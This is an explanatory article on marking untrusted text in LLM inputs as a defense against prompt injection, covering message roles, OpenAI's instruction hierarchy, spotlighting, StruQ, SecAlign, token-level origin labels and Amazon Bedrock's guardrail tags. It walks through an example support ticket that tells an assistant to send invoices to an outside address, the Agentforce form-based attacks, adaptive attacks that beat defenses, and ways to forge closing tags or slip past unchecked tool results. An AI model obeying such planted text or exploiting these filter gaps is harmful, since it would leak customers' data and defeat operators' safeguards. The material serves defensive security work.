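# Marking untrusted text for language models: how often callers do it, and why they skip it

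## What it means to mark untrusted text, and who has to do it

Most people use a large language model (LLM) through an application, such as a help-desk assistant or a coding tool, and the application's code decides what text the model receives. Some of that text, such as the body of an email, a web page, or a product review, comes from strangers. Text is untrusted if someone other than the developer or the authenticated user could have written it. Marking means telling the model, or a filter or runtime around it, which pieces of the input are untrusted. Many defenses against prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows untrusted text as if it were an instruction, don't work until someone has marked that text.

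The caller usually has to mark untrusted text, because the caller assembles the input. "Caller" here means both the application code that does this and the developer who wrote it.

### How an application builds a model's input

Suppose a company gives its support staff an assistant. For each request, the application's code puts three things into the model's input: the developer's instructions (a fixed text about tone, policy and what the assistant may do), the staff member's request, and whatever material the task needs, such as customer records, help pages and past tickets. The assistant may also have tools, which are functions that the application runs when the model outputs a call to them. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that retrieve information from tools that change something, for instance by sending an email. An application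 in which a model plans and carries out steps with such tools is an agent. Whatever the tools return also goes into the model's next input.

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that software cuts text into. Chat interfaces let the caller put text into separate messages, each with a role such as user or tool, but the roles become tags in the same sequence. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), the tool tag is supposed to mean that the model should use the content and never obey it. Any effect the tag has comes from training. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that inside the model there is only the next token to predict, with no distinction between data and instructions.

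Telephone networks once had the same problem. Switches took control signals over the same line as voices, so anyone who whistled the right tones could operate them. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), phone companies ended this in the 1980s by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Current LLMs have no such channel.

### A ticket's way into the prompt

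A visitor uses the company's public contact form to complain about an invoice, then adds a sentence telling any software that might process the message to send this account's recent invoices to an outside address.

The form handler receives this text in a web request from an anonymous visitor. At that point the program can correctly label the text as untrusted, since anyone can use the form. The handler then writes a row to a table of tickets, with columns for the customer, the subject, the body and the time. Unless the developer added a column for origin, the row doesn't record it. (This doesn't endanger the database, because a properly written insert treats the body as plain data.) A week later a staff member asks the assistant to deal with the account's open tickets. The code queries the table and gets back strings, the same type as the developer's own instructions and the notes that colleagues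 typed into the same system. It pastes them under a heading and sends the result to the model. Joining the strings removes any remaining record of origin, because the combined string doesn't show where one ended and the next began.

The model cannot be relied on to work out where each piece of text in its context came from. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, says that one of the inherent weaknesses of LLMs is that they may treat untrusted text as equal to trusted text when both are in the same context.

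If the assistant sends the invoices, the ticket was an indirect prompt injection, the kind that arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. If the visitor had typed the same sentence into the assistant's customer chat, the injection would have been direct, because the application's own user wrote it. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two by the attacker's access. In their account, an indirect attacker never interacts with the agent and only plants text where the agent may later fetch it. The planted text can be invisible to people. Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a shared document contained instructions in white, size-one type.

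The ticket is invented, but real attacks have taken the same route. In September 2026 the security firm Zenity published an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that an outsider could submit a public Web-to-Lead form, whose contents go straight into customer records, and wait for an agent to process the record during ordinary work. The planted text then made the agent look up company names and deal sizes and leak them, with no login or click required. Salesforce's August fix repaired the filter on outgoing links, so the data could no longer leave that way. Paganini (2025) reported in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* that another team had abused the same kind of form a year earlier.

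Security engineers had terms for such a route long before LLMs. A source is where untrusted data enters a program, here the contact form. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if untrusted data reaches it, here the tool that sends email. Data from a source is tainted, as is anything computed from it. Taint tracking follows tainted data through the program to detect when it reaches a sink. A label is the machine-readable record of the marking, such as a database column or a wrapper around the text. When data is combined, information-flow control systems also combine the labels, and they allow an action only if the resulting label permits it.

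A label of this sort records the channel a text came through, not whether the text is true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which also deals with poisoned agent memory, defines an entry's trust level this way. An honest complaint about an invoice therefore gets the same label as the attack. Ordinary code can apply these labels because nobody has to judge the content, but the labels can't distinguish malicious tickets from the rest.

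### Four ways to get it wrong

The simplest marking error is omission. The developer fetches the tickets and pastes them in without telling the model or the filter that they came from outside. The developer may not know that the text needs marking, or may think of the tickets as the company's own data because they came from its database.

That second thought also leads people to mark untrusted text as trusted. *MemLineage* (2026), a design for tracking the origin of agent memories, describes the typical case, in which cryptography can prove that a result came from the named tool, but the contents come from whoever wrote the page or record that the tool read. A wrong label may well be worse than none. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six current models as an office agent with a long-term memory. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry in view and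 used one of them, it used the trusted one. A planted entry mistakenly labeled as trusted would presumably be preferred too.

The opposite error, marking trusted text as untrusted, makes the model less useful but doesn't let an attacker in. In one of Motwani's test conditions, the memory merged entries about the same topic and gave the merged entry the lowest trust level among them, so the user's own statements were labeled as a stranger's. Models that respected the labels then asked the user again for details they already had. With no attacker present, the share of requests these models completed correctly without asking fell by as much as 30 percentage points. A team that sees this in its own product has a strong incentive to loosen the marking.

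Finally, a correct label can be lost when strings are joined or text is stored. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that vector databases, which retrieve text by similarity of meaning, often carry little trust metadata, and calls for a record of origin that lasts through splitting, indexing, retrieval and summarizing. Summaries are especially risky. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models condense what an agent had seen into short memories, and found that a web page's suggestion to resume some workflow could become a note about the user's own habits. This happened at least 95.8% of the time in the cases they built from AgentDojo, a standard test set for agents. A reviewer who checked only the code that first took in the page would miss the problem.

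The harm from a missing label depends on how the system treats unlabeled text. A fail-open system leaves the text unprotected and raises no error, so the application works, its tests pass, and the developer sees no sign of the omission until someone attacks. When metadata is missing, the memory firewall that Xu and colleagues built instead assumes an unknown source, no user confirmation and the most restrictive risk class. A forgotten label there blocks a legitimate action, so someone notices and complains. Secure by default is the broader term for designs in which the easiest code to write is safe and the unsafe route requires an explicit, visible step. Such designs do not protect against a developer who takes that step wrongly and marks untrusted text as trusted.

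### The arithmetic of coverage

Let *m* be the share of untrusted inputs that the caller marks. Let *a1* be the attack success rate on marked inputs, that is, the share of injection attempts that make the model do what the attacker wanted, and let *a0* be the rate on unmarked ones. If attempts fall on the inputs at random, the average success rate is

*m · a1 + (1 − m) · a0*

With the invented values *m* = 0.9, *a1* = 1% and *a0* = 40%, the average attack success rate is 4.9%, with 0.9 percentage points from marked inputs and 4 from unmarked ones. The tenth of the inputs that the developer missed therefore causes about four fifths of the successful attacks. Reducing *a1* to zero with a perfect defense for marked text would lower the average only to 4%, while raising *m* to 0.99 without changing the defense would lower it to 1.4%. At these rates, unmarked inputs account for most of the successful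 attacks until *m* passes about 97.6%.

Motwani's experiment measured both rates. Each model went through 60 simulated sessions with 150 planted items, once with no labels and once with labels that the model could see but nothing enforced. The table combines those results with an invented coverage of 90%.

| Model | Unlabeled (*a0*) | Labeled (*a1*) | Average at *m* = 0.9 | Part due to unmarked inputs |
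|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 69.6% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 4.3% | all |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 5.0% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 16.3% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 2.3% | all |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 1.1% | 18% |

For Sonnet, Luna and Gemini, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from text the caller forgot to label. For Llama the labels hardly matter, and a developer would do better to change the model or enforce the labels in code. The blended estimate is rough because Motwani labeled everything or nothing, never nine items in ten. Untrusted entries in the labeled runs also expired after 20 sessions, which may explain a little of the drop. The planted texts were fixed templates, and an attacker who adapts would succeed more often.

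An attacker who can choose the entry point succeeds more often than the average. Suppose the assistant draws on 20 kinds of source, such as tickets, attachments, calendar invitations and web pages, and the developer marks each with an independent probability of 0.95. The chance that all 20 are marked is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one is unmarked. At the same invented success rates, an attacker who always finds an unmarked source when there is one succeeds about 26% of the time, compared with an average of just under 3% at 95% coverage. The attacker may not need skill to find it, because they can send the same text through every channel that accepts text from the public. To get the chance of an unmarked source below 5%, the developer would have to mark each kind with a probability of about 99.7%.

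The weak assumption here is that mistakes in marking different sources are independent. If one shared function marks all 20 sources, the developer gets them all right or all wrong. The chance of an opening then falls back to 5%, but a mistake leaves all 20 sources open at once. Real applications probably fall somewhere between these cases.

### Whether marking works, and whether it happens

Whether a defense holds once the text is marked (*a1* in the formula) is a separate question from whether the caller marks the text at all (*m*), and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. People who argue about marking often treat these as one question.

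There is a good deal of research on *a1*, and much of it is discouraging for defenses that consist of showing the model a mark. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of a passage more by how it sounds than by its tag, so correctly marked text can still pass for the user's. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarizes a test of twelve defenses by Nasr, Carlini and others. Spotlighting, a technique that makes untrusted text visibly distinct to the model, let through 28% of fixed attacks and 99% of attacks that adapted to it. When *a1* is 99%, even marking all untrusted text stops almost no attacks. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), by the database company Supabase, reports a milder result from practice. The company's connector for AI tools wrapped query results in warnings, with no work for the developer, and this reduced the risk without removing it.

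Defenses that enforce labels outside the model do much better. With enforcement on, no planted item succeeded on five of Motwani's six models. About 5% succeeded on Llama, each time because a simulated careless user approved a confirmation request. But these results assume correct labels. Motwani's threat model treats the runtime's labels as trusted, and Xu and colleagues state that mislabeling by the platform breaks their guarantee. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which presents a tracker for agents' tool calls, concedes that the mechanism is "only as good as the trust labels attached to tool outputs" and that its caution shifts the burden to whoever assigns trust when data comes in. The stronger the enforcement, the more of the remaining risk depends on *m*, and an experiment in which the researchers do the labeling cannot measure that.

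## Message roles and quoted blocks in model APIs

Most callers can mark text without installing anything, because chat APIs already let them assign each message a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). They can also put quotation marks or tags around parts of the text. Providers train their models to give an instruction more or less weight depending on where it appears. But if a caller puts a stranger's text in a developer message, even a model that has learned this perfectly will treat the text as coming from the developer.

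### Who may instruct an OpenAI model

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. Root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. System instructions also come from OpenAI but can vary between products. The developer's instructions rank next, followed by the user's, then guidelines, which are defaults that the model may drop when the context suggests it. The lowest level has no authority and covers tool results, the model's own earlier messages, images, attached files, and quoted text in any message, whoever sent it.

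The model is supposed to decide which instructions to follow in two steps. It first collects as candidates everything in the Spec and the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages. It then drops candidates that conflict with higher-level instructions, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. Text in the no-authority class becomes a candidate only if a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it.

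OpenAI gives the example of a spam filter whose developer puts a blog comment between triple quotation marks. The comment advertises a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models claiming that it is definitely not spam. The model should still classify the comment as spam. In another example, the developer asks the model to use a customer's quoted preferences only as a guide to style. The model should add the thank-you line the customer wants but refuse the free shipping the customer also demands.

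The newest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganization around five values. The chain of command now comes under the first value, faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI now names manipulation by third parties as one of three main risks.

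Controlling side effects was a root rule in the 2025 version, but Mowshowitz notes that it is now a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. This smaller change may matter for unmarked text, because the 2025 version told the model to take special care over side effects when it was unclear where an instruction came from, and to lean toward asking before any action with serious consequences.

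These rules describe what OpenAI is aiming for. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI still says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and adds that only use will show how close they come.

### What the developer has to write

The rule about quoted text in OpenAI's first Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, covered text in quotation marks, YAML, JSON and XML. The 2025 version adds untrusted_text blocks. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put untrusted data in these blocks "when available", and otherwise to use YAML, JSON or XML. Without such formatting, the company warns, it may be extremely difficult for the model to distinguish an attacker's instructions from the developer's.

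Quoted blocks also need escaping, which OpenAI mentions in a parenthesis, because untrusted text can be written to close the block early. Suppose the code wraps each support ticket in an XML tag, and a visitor types the matching closing tag halfway through a complaint. Unless the code has escaped the angle brackets, the rest of the complaint lands outside the block as plain text, and in a developer message it then has the developer's authority. A JSON library escapes the ticket automatically when the developer uses it to build the whole object, but a template that inserts the ticket between two quotation marks doesn't. YAML relies on indentation, so the code has to indent every line of the ticket, and one missed line break is enough to put text outside the block.

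The untrusted_text block might avoid this problem, but the passage that recommends it doesn't show developers how to write one. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI lists untrusted text as a kind of message content, warns that some of its definitions describe features still under development, and refers readers to the API documentation for what is currently available.

In a 2025 thread on OpenAI's forum, *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, a developer who had read the Spec asked whether they were formatting the blocks correctly. They were building a tool that summarizes meeting minutes. Their code escaped the input, fenced it with three backticks and the word untrusted_text, and sent it to gpt-3.5-turbo. Instructions planted in the input had no effect. Someone replied that gpt-3.5-turbo predates the blocks. That person had found gpt-4.1 less likely to obey planted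 instructions when the blocks were used, but didn't say whether the syntax was right.

The developer's test had no unfenced version for comparison, so the model may have just been following its instruction to write a summary. A careful developer who had found the advice and escaped the text still couldn't tell whether it was marked, though we can't infer from one thread how many developers are confused.

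The Spec's description of the user role could also mislead developers. OpenAI defines the role as input from end users, but also as "a catch-all" for other data meant for the model. A developer who follows this definition will put retrieved documents in the user message, which is safe under the Spec's rules only if the code also quotes them.

If the developer forgets to mark untrusted text, the model is supposed to guess where it begins and ends, treat it as quoted, and ask before doing anything irreversible. In OpenAI's example, a user pastes an article on productivity whose last line asks for a search of the user's email for social security numbers. The model should draft the summary the user wanted, point out the odd line and send nothing. This makes the API less fail-open, but the protection then depends on the model recognizing untrusted text by its content, which marking was supposed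 to make unnecessary.

### One ticket in three places

When a staff member asks the assistant to deal with the account's open tickets, the earlier invoice complaint with the planted request can reach the model as the developer's words, as the staff member's, or as data.

| Where the code puts the ticket | What the model is told about it | Authority under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Developer message (the "system prompt" in many APIs), unquoted | The developer wrote it | Developer: above the staff member |
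| User message, unquoted | The staff member wrote it | User: equal to the staff member's request |
| Escaped quoted block in either message | It is data that someone supplied | None by default |
| Tool result | A program returned it | None by default |

An attacker's text in the developer message formally outranks the user's instructions. Suppose the staff member using the assistant adds that nothing should leave the company. The ticket contradicts this from a higher level, so a model going by the order of authority alone would follow the ticket. The model may still refuse because it suspects a mistake or notices that the sentence doesn't sound like the developer, but those are guesses about content.

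When the request and the tickets are both in the user message, their order matters. A later instruction at the same level replaces an earlier one, so if the template puts the tickets after the request, an attacker's instruction in a ticket can override the request. Putting the request last helps only when the two instructions conflict. "Deal with these tickets" doesn't conflict with an instruction to send some invoices, so reversing the order wouldn't help in that case.

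A quoted block or a tool result removes the ticket's authority, and an agent often gets the second without any effort by its developer. When the model looks up tickets by calling a tool, the usual code returns the output in a message with the tool role. An application that fetches the tickets first and then calls the model has no tool call to answer. Its developer has to quote the tickets, or else write an assistant message containing an invented tool call and attach the tickets as its result. OpenAI allows this, since developers may send assistant messages that the model never produced. It is an odd thing to have to think of, and pasting the tickets under a heading takes one line. (The roles and the pasted variables are both visible in source code, so a scanner can look for wrong placement.)

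OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the October 2025 update lets models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The main use is in coding, where someone who asks an agent to add a feature generally wants it to follow the project's README and its AGENTS file, which holds instructions for coding agents. The agent reads both files through tools. The model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended, and ask about those that could do serious damage.

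The tickets are a hard case for this rule because the staff member wants the assistant to act on customers' requests. An honest customer may well ask for a copy of last month's invoice at a new address, and that request has the same form as the attack. Marking the ticket removes its authority, but acting on the request restores some of it. OpenAI therefore asks developers not only to assign a role but also to tell the model enough about each tool for it to judge how far to trust the output and how much the user knows about it. In OpenAI's example, an AGENTS file in the current project deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, although both arrive as tool results. For the help desk, the developer would have to explain that anyone on the internet can write a ticket.

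### Anthropic's and Google's versions

Anthropic ranks sources similarly. Its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026, puts Anthropic first, then operators (its word for the businesses and developers who build on the model), then users. Claude should treat instructions in shared documents, search results or tool outputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains a demand, Claude should take into account that the demand is there but not obey it.

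Anthropic's Messages API has a separate field for the system prompt and two main roles, user and assistant. A tool result goes in a user message as a block with its own type, so only the block type distinguishes the stranger's ticket from the staff member's request. Google's Gemini API also has a separate system instruction and two main roles, user and model, and puts a function's output in a typed part of a message.

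Anthropic and Google have both recommended tags for documents that the application fetches itself. Anthropic's prompting guide for long inputs recommends wrapping each document in XML tags, naming its source in another tag, and putting the documents above the question. Google's guide for Gemini 3 recommends XML-style tags or headings to separate context from the task. Both guides present this mainly as a way to get better answers. Developers who follow them will often mark untrusted text decently by accident, but those who tag documents for readability have no particular reason to escape the documents' contents.

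An application that works with several providers needs code to translate between these formats. If that code put the tool result containing the ticket into a user message as ordinary text, the ticket would move from the last row of the table to the second, but the request would still be valid and the answers would look the same.

### Training a model to rank its sources

The practice of training models to prioritize instructions by role goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI. They used two kinds of training examples. In the first, they split a harmless request into pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had seen the whole request in one place. In the second, a lower-level message contradicted a higher-level one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level message.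 They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as the second kind.

In GPT-3.5 Turbo, this training improved resistance to system prompt extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) rose by more than 30%, although the training had not covered them. These figures compare a trained model with an untrained one, not marked text with unmarked text. Every test message was already in its proper role, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a document is put in the wrong one. The training could even make that case worse, because it teaches the model to obey the developer's message more firmly, whoever wrote it.

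Newer models do far better on such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) introduced an automated attacker, a model trained through self-play, partly because the company's latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection.

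The remaining failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded 287 times as often. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance, an attacker would need about 24 tickets for an even chance that at least one works. Attempts on the same model probably aren't independent, so this is only a rough estimate of how much repeated attempts help. The 2.87% is also a figure for *a1*, the success rate on marked text, if the test put its planted text in the location the Spec specifies. Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker more by style than by tag, which may explain some of the failures.

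### Changing how the text looks

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft changed the untrusted text rather than the model, so that the text would look foreign throughout. The simplest variant puts markers around a document, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Datamarking replaces the spaces in the document with an unusual character, so a ticket might read "please^send^the^invoices", with a reminder at every word that the text is untrusted. A third variant encodes the whole document in Base64, which represents data as letters and digits, but only the stronger models of the time could read it reliably.

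On GPT models, the better variants of spotlighting cut attack success from more than 50% to below 2%. Putting markers around the document helped much less, and an attacker who knows the markers can imitate them. These tests used fixed attacks written without regard to the defense, and adaptive attacks by Nasr, Carlini and others later got past spotlighting almost every time.

Spotlighting takes a good deal of work for the caller, whose code has to find each untrusted passage, transform it, and explain the scheme in the system prompt, preferably with a marker chosen at random for every request. If the code fails to transform a passage, the model sees it as normal prose. The passage may then look more trustworthy than it would have with no defense, because the system prompt describes untrusted text as having odd characters in it.

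### A separate argument for data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) automates part of this work. The application passes its instructions and its data to a front end as two separate strings. The front end joins them with reserved tokens that ordinary text cannot contain, and it deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data, so the developer doesn't have to escape anything. The researchers then trained the model to ignore instructions planted in the data, using examples where the right answer does so.

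On 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Mistral, attacks written by hand succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for an effective string of tokens nearly always worked on the undefended Llama model, and still worked more than half the time on the defended one.

*SecAlign*, by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), keeps the two strings and changes the training. For each planted instruction, it trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores the instruction over one that obeys it. Reported attack success rates fell below 10%, even for attacks far more sophisticated than those in the training data.

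That result didn't hold up against attacks designed to break it. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that steers the model's attention toward the planted text. It succeeded against these defenses up to 70% of the time, with a modest increase in attack length. The attack assumes access to the model's weights, which is realistic for open models but less so for hosted ones. Adaptive attacks in the study by Nasr, Carlini and others also beat Meta SecAlign, a larger successor, 96% of the time.

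The caller has less to do here than with spotlighting, but still has to keep the instructions and the untrusted text separate. A developer can join the instructions and the ticket into one string, pass that as the instruction and leave the data argument empty. The code will run, and the model will treat the whole string as trusted.

Meta SecAlign adds a message role named `input` for untrusted data and reserves the `user` role for instructions. If a team swaps this model into an application that has always put documents in the user message, the application still works, but the documents get no protection until someone rewrites the code that builds the requests.

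### A label on every token

Delimiters and reserved tokens mark only where a passage begins and ends, so the model has to keep track of whether text is inside or outside the passage, even deep inside a long document. Some newer designs instead label each token with its origin.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks data by rotating the embedding of each data token, the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model, by 90 degrees. Instruction tokens are left unchanged, so the same word has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. The method adds no parameters, but the caller has to specify which tokens are data. The researchers used ordinary instruction training without attack examples, then measured whether the models carried out test commands hidden in the data. The models separated instructions from data better than ordinary models did and were more resistant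 to prompt injection, without becoming less useful.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further and build the label into every layer. Their application assigns each token to one of four numbered "rings". Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions, ring 1 for the model's own earlier output, ring 2 for the user's direct input, and ring 3 for anything from outside. If *e* is a token's normal embedding and *r* its ring, the model receives

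*x = e + α · E(r)*

where *E(r)* is a vector that the model learns for each ring and *α* is a learned scale. The scale is there because the normalization steps inside the network would otherwise dilute the signal.

The second change affects attention, the mechanism by which the model decides how much each token draws on each earlier one. In a standard transformer the score between two tokens depends only on their content. Here it becomes

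*score(i, j) = h(i) · h(j) / √d + b(r(i), r(j))*

where *h* is a token's current representation, *d* its dimension, and *b* a learned number for each pair of rings. The number for the model's own output looking at ring 3 becomes strongly negative, while the one for its output looking at the user's words stays near zero. Attention weights grow with the exponential of the score, so an invented value of −5 would cut the weight of an outside token about 150-fold before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

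Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models in two stages, first teaching them what the rings mean and then training them to resist injections. They report attack success rates near zero on four sets of indirect injections, including sets unlike the training data. They also say the model withstood attacks optimized against it with full access to its weights, but they ran those attacks themselves, and SecAlign's results also looked good until other people attacked it.

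A help-desk team would also want to test how well the model reads text in ring 3. The formal requirement that the model stay as useful as before covers only rings 0 to 2, but an assistant that answers tickets has to read ring 3 closely, and the model has learned to attend to that ring less. Its general instruction-following stayed comparable to the original model's, but that isn't quite the same skill as close reading.

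The design assumes that the application labels text correctly and, in its threat model, that the attacker can't influence how the labels are assigned. Zhang and colleagues argue that correct labeling is easy, because the application already knows whether a piece of text came from the system prompt, the model, the user or an outside document. The application does know this when a ticket arrives through the contact form, but not after the ticket has passed through a database that doesn't record its origin.

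Some text also fits the rings badly. An article that a user pastes into the chat is direct user input, so it goes in ring 2, along with any instructions planted in it. When the model summarizes a hostile ticket, the summary is its own earlier output, so it goes in ring 1 and is no longer suppressed as ring 3 text. Xu and colleagues found the same kind of laundering in agents' memories. OpenAI's rule is stricter here because it gives the model's earlier messages no authority either.

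A hosted model with such an architecture would also need a way to receive the rings. The easiest way for a provider would be to derive them from the messages, roles and blocks that chat APIs already take. Existing applications would then get token-level protection without code changes, but any mistakes in where they place text would remain. For example, a ticket pasted into the system prompt would enter the model as ring 0.

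## Amazon Bedrock's input tags, a filter that is off until the caller tags

Amazon Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that companies use to run language models in their own applications. It has more than 225,000 active customers, according to AWS's *ICYMI* (2026). A customer can attach a guardrail, a stored set of filters for the model's input and output, to a model call. One filter looks for prompt attacks. On two of Bedrock's operations for calling a model, that filter checks nothing unless the caller has put special tags around some of the text. The call succeeds with or without the tags, so the filter fails open by default, and AWS documents this plainly.

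### Why the filter needs tags

The filter covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and, in the Standard tier, attempts to extract the system prompt, according to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS defines all of these as user prompts. The filter therefore checks text planted in a document for these attacks only if the caller tags that text as user input.

AWS explains the need for tags with the example of a banking assistant. The developer's instruction tells the model that it is a polite assistant for banking questions. An attacker then types that the model is a chemistry expert and asks how to make sulfuric acid. Both texts give the model a role and a job, so a classifier that receives them as one string has little basis for flagging only the attacker's. If it flagged the developer's instruction too, it would block every request. AWS therefore asks the caller to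 tag the user's input, and the filter checks only the tagged text.

According to a note on the same page, callers must always use the tags with InvokeModel and InvokeModelWithResponseStream (the same operation, but with the answer sent in pieces). Without the tags, prompt attacks "will not be filtered."

The other filters check the whole prompt when it has no tags, so only prompt attacks go unchecked, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. A developer who tests a new guardrail with an untagged insult will see it blocked and may conclude that the whole guardrail works. AWS's more general descriptions could reinforce that impression. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes InvokeModel as evaluating the input against the configured policies, and doesn't mention that untagged input isn't checked for prompt attacks. *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions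 Using the Strands Agents SDK* presents tags as a refinement that lets the guardrail skip trusted text.

AWS could have made Bedrock reject untagged requests when the prompt-attack filter is on, since the service can detect both conditions. (Safe types in web programming go further by preventing code that skips the safe route from compiling.) Bedrock does fail closed in another case, which somebody will notice within minutes. If an administrator puts a malformed guardrail identifier in an organization-wide policy, every Bedrock call in the affected accounts fails, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*.

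### Tagging a request

For each request, the caller's code generates a random suffix of up to 20 letters and digits and puts it in the `tagSuffix` configuration field. It then puts an XML tag around each passage that the guardrail should check. The tag's name is the reserved prefix `amazon-bedrock-guardrails-guardContent` followed by an underscore and the suffix. The code can use the tag several times in one prompt but can't nest it.

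The suffix has to change because, as with other quoted blocks, an attacker who knows the closing tag can end the block early. The examples in AWS's documentation use "xyz". If the help-desk developer copies that into production, the guardrail will check a ticket only up to a forged closing tag, but the model will still process the rest. A very short suffix is also risky. AWS allows a suffix of one character, and an attacker could put all 62 possible closing tags in one ticket.

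Once a prompt contains a tag, the guardrail checks only the tagged text. If a developer tags only the staff member's question to turn on the prompt-attack filter, the hate and violence filters stop checking the tickets. The tag marks text to be checked, which is slightly different from marking it as untrusted, and AWS recommends tagging selectively to save time and money.

AWS also gives conflicting advice on what to tag. Its tagging page suggests that when an application retrieves search results from trusted documentation, only the user's query may need checking. But AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents* says it is essential to tag retrieved content, data from third-party APIs and earlier model output as user input. Both can be right, because a company has more reason to trust its own manuals than support tickets. But a developer who used the first example as a template for all retrieval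 would leave support tickets untagged, and no filter would check them.

Tagging can also break a call that worked before. In a question listed in AWS re:Post's *All Content tagged with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a developer reports that InvokeModel returned an error when they combined a managed prompt, a guardrail and input tags. A developer who gets this error might be tempted to delete the tags.

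### The other ways into Bedrock

The table shows how coverage differs between interfaces when the caller uses no tags.

| Interface | What the prompt-attack filter reads without tags | Tool results and retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| InvokeModel, with or without streaming | Nothing | Only inside tags |
| Converse | All message text, but not the system prompt | Never tool results; documents if the code pastes them into a message |
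| ApplyGuardrail | Whatever the caller submits as input | Only if the caller submits them as input |
| Bedrock Agents | The user's input | Not tool results |
| Knowledge Bases | The user's query | Not retrieved passages |

Converse, which takes structured messages instead of one raw request body, has the safer default. Its equivalent of the tag is a content block called guardContent. With no such block, the guardrail reads all the message text, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. One block anywhere in the messages makes it skip the rest. (AWS also gives an example where a word filter still reads text outside the blocks, so the rule isn't quite absolute.)

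The guardrail on a Converse call never checks tool results, with or without blocks. If a developer puts tickets in a tool result to take away their authority, the filter therefore skips them. The system prompt is the worst place for a ticket, because it gives the ticket authority and the guardrail still doesn't check it unless the code wraps it in a block.

AWS's ready-made services have a similar gap. A guardrail on a Bedrock Agent checks the user's input and the final answer, and AWS tells developers who want tool data checked to add their own calls to ApplyGuardrail. According to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*, the guardrail doesn't check the passages a knowledge base supplies for an answer.

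ApplyGuardrail runs the filters on any text without calling a model. The caller must declare the text's source, and AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) gives INPUT for text from a user and OUTPUT for text from the model, so neither value fits a tool result. AWS's sample code for the Strands agent toolkit submits tool results as OUTPUT, which applies the output policies. But AWS's API example configures the prompt-attack filter only for input. An agent built from the sample therefore probably doesn't check web pages for injected instructions, even though its developer added a hook in the right place.

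In June 2026, AWS released a newer operation, InvokeGuardrailChecks, for use inside agent loops. It accepts three roles (system, user and assistant), so the caller again has to decide which one to give a tool result. A check runs only if the request names it, according to AWS's *Concepts*, and the operation returns scores without blocking anything. The caller can forget to request the prompt-attack check, or run it and ignore the score.

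### Taking the decision away from the caller

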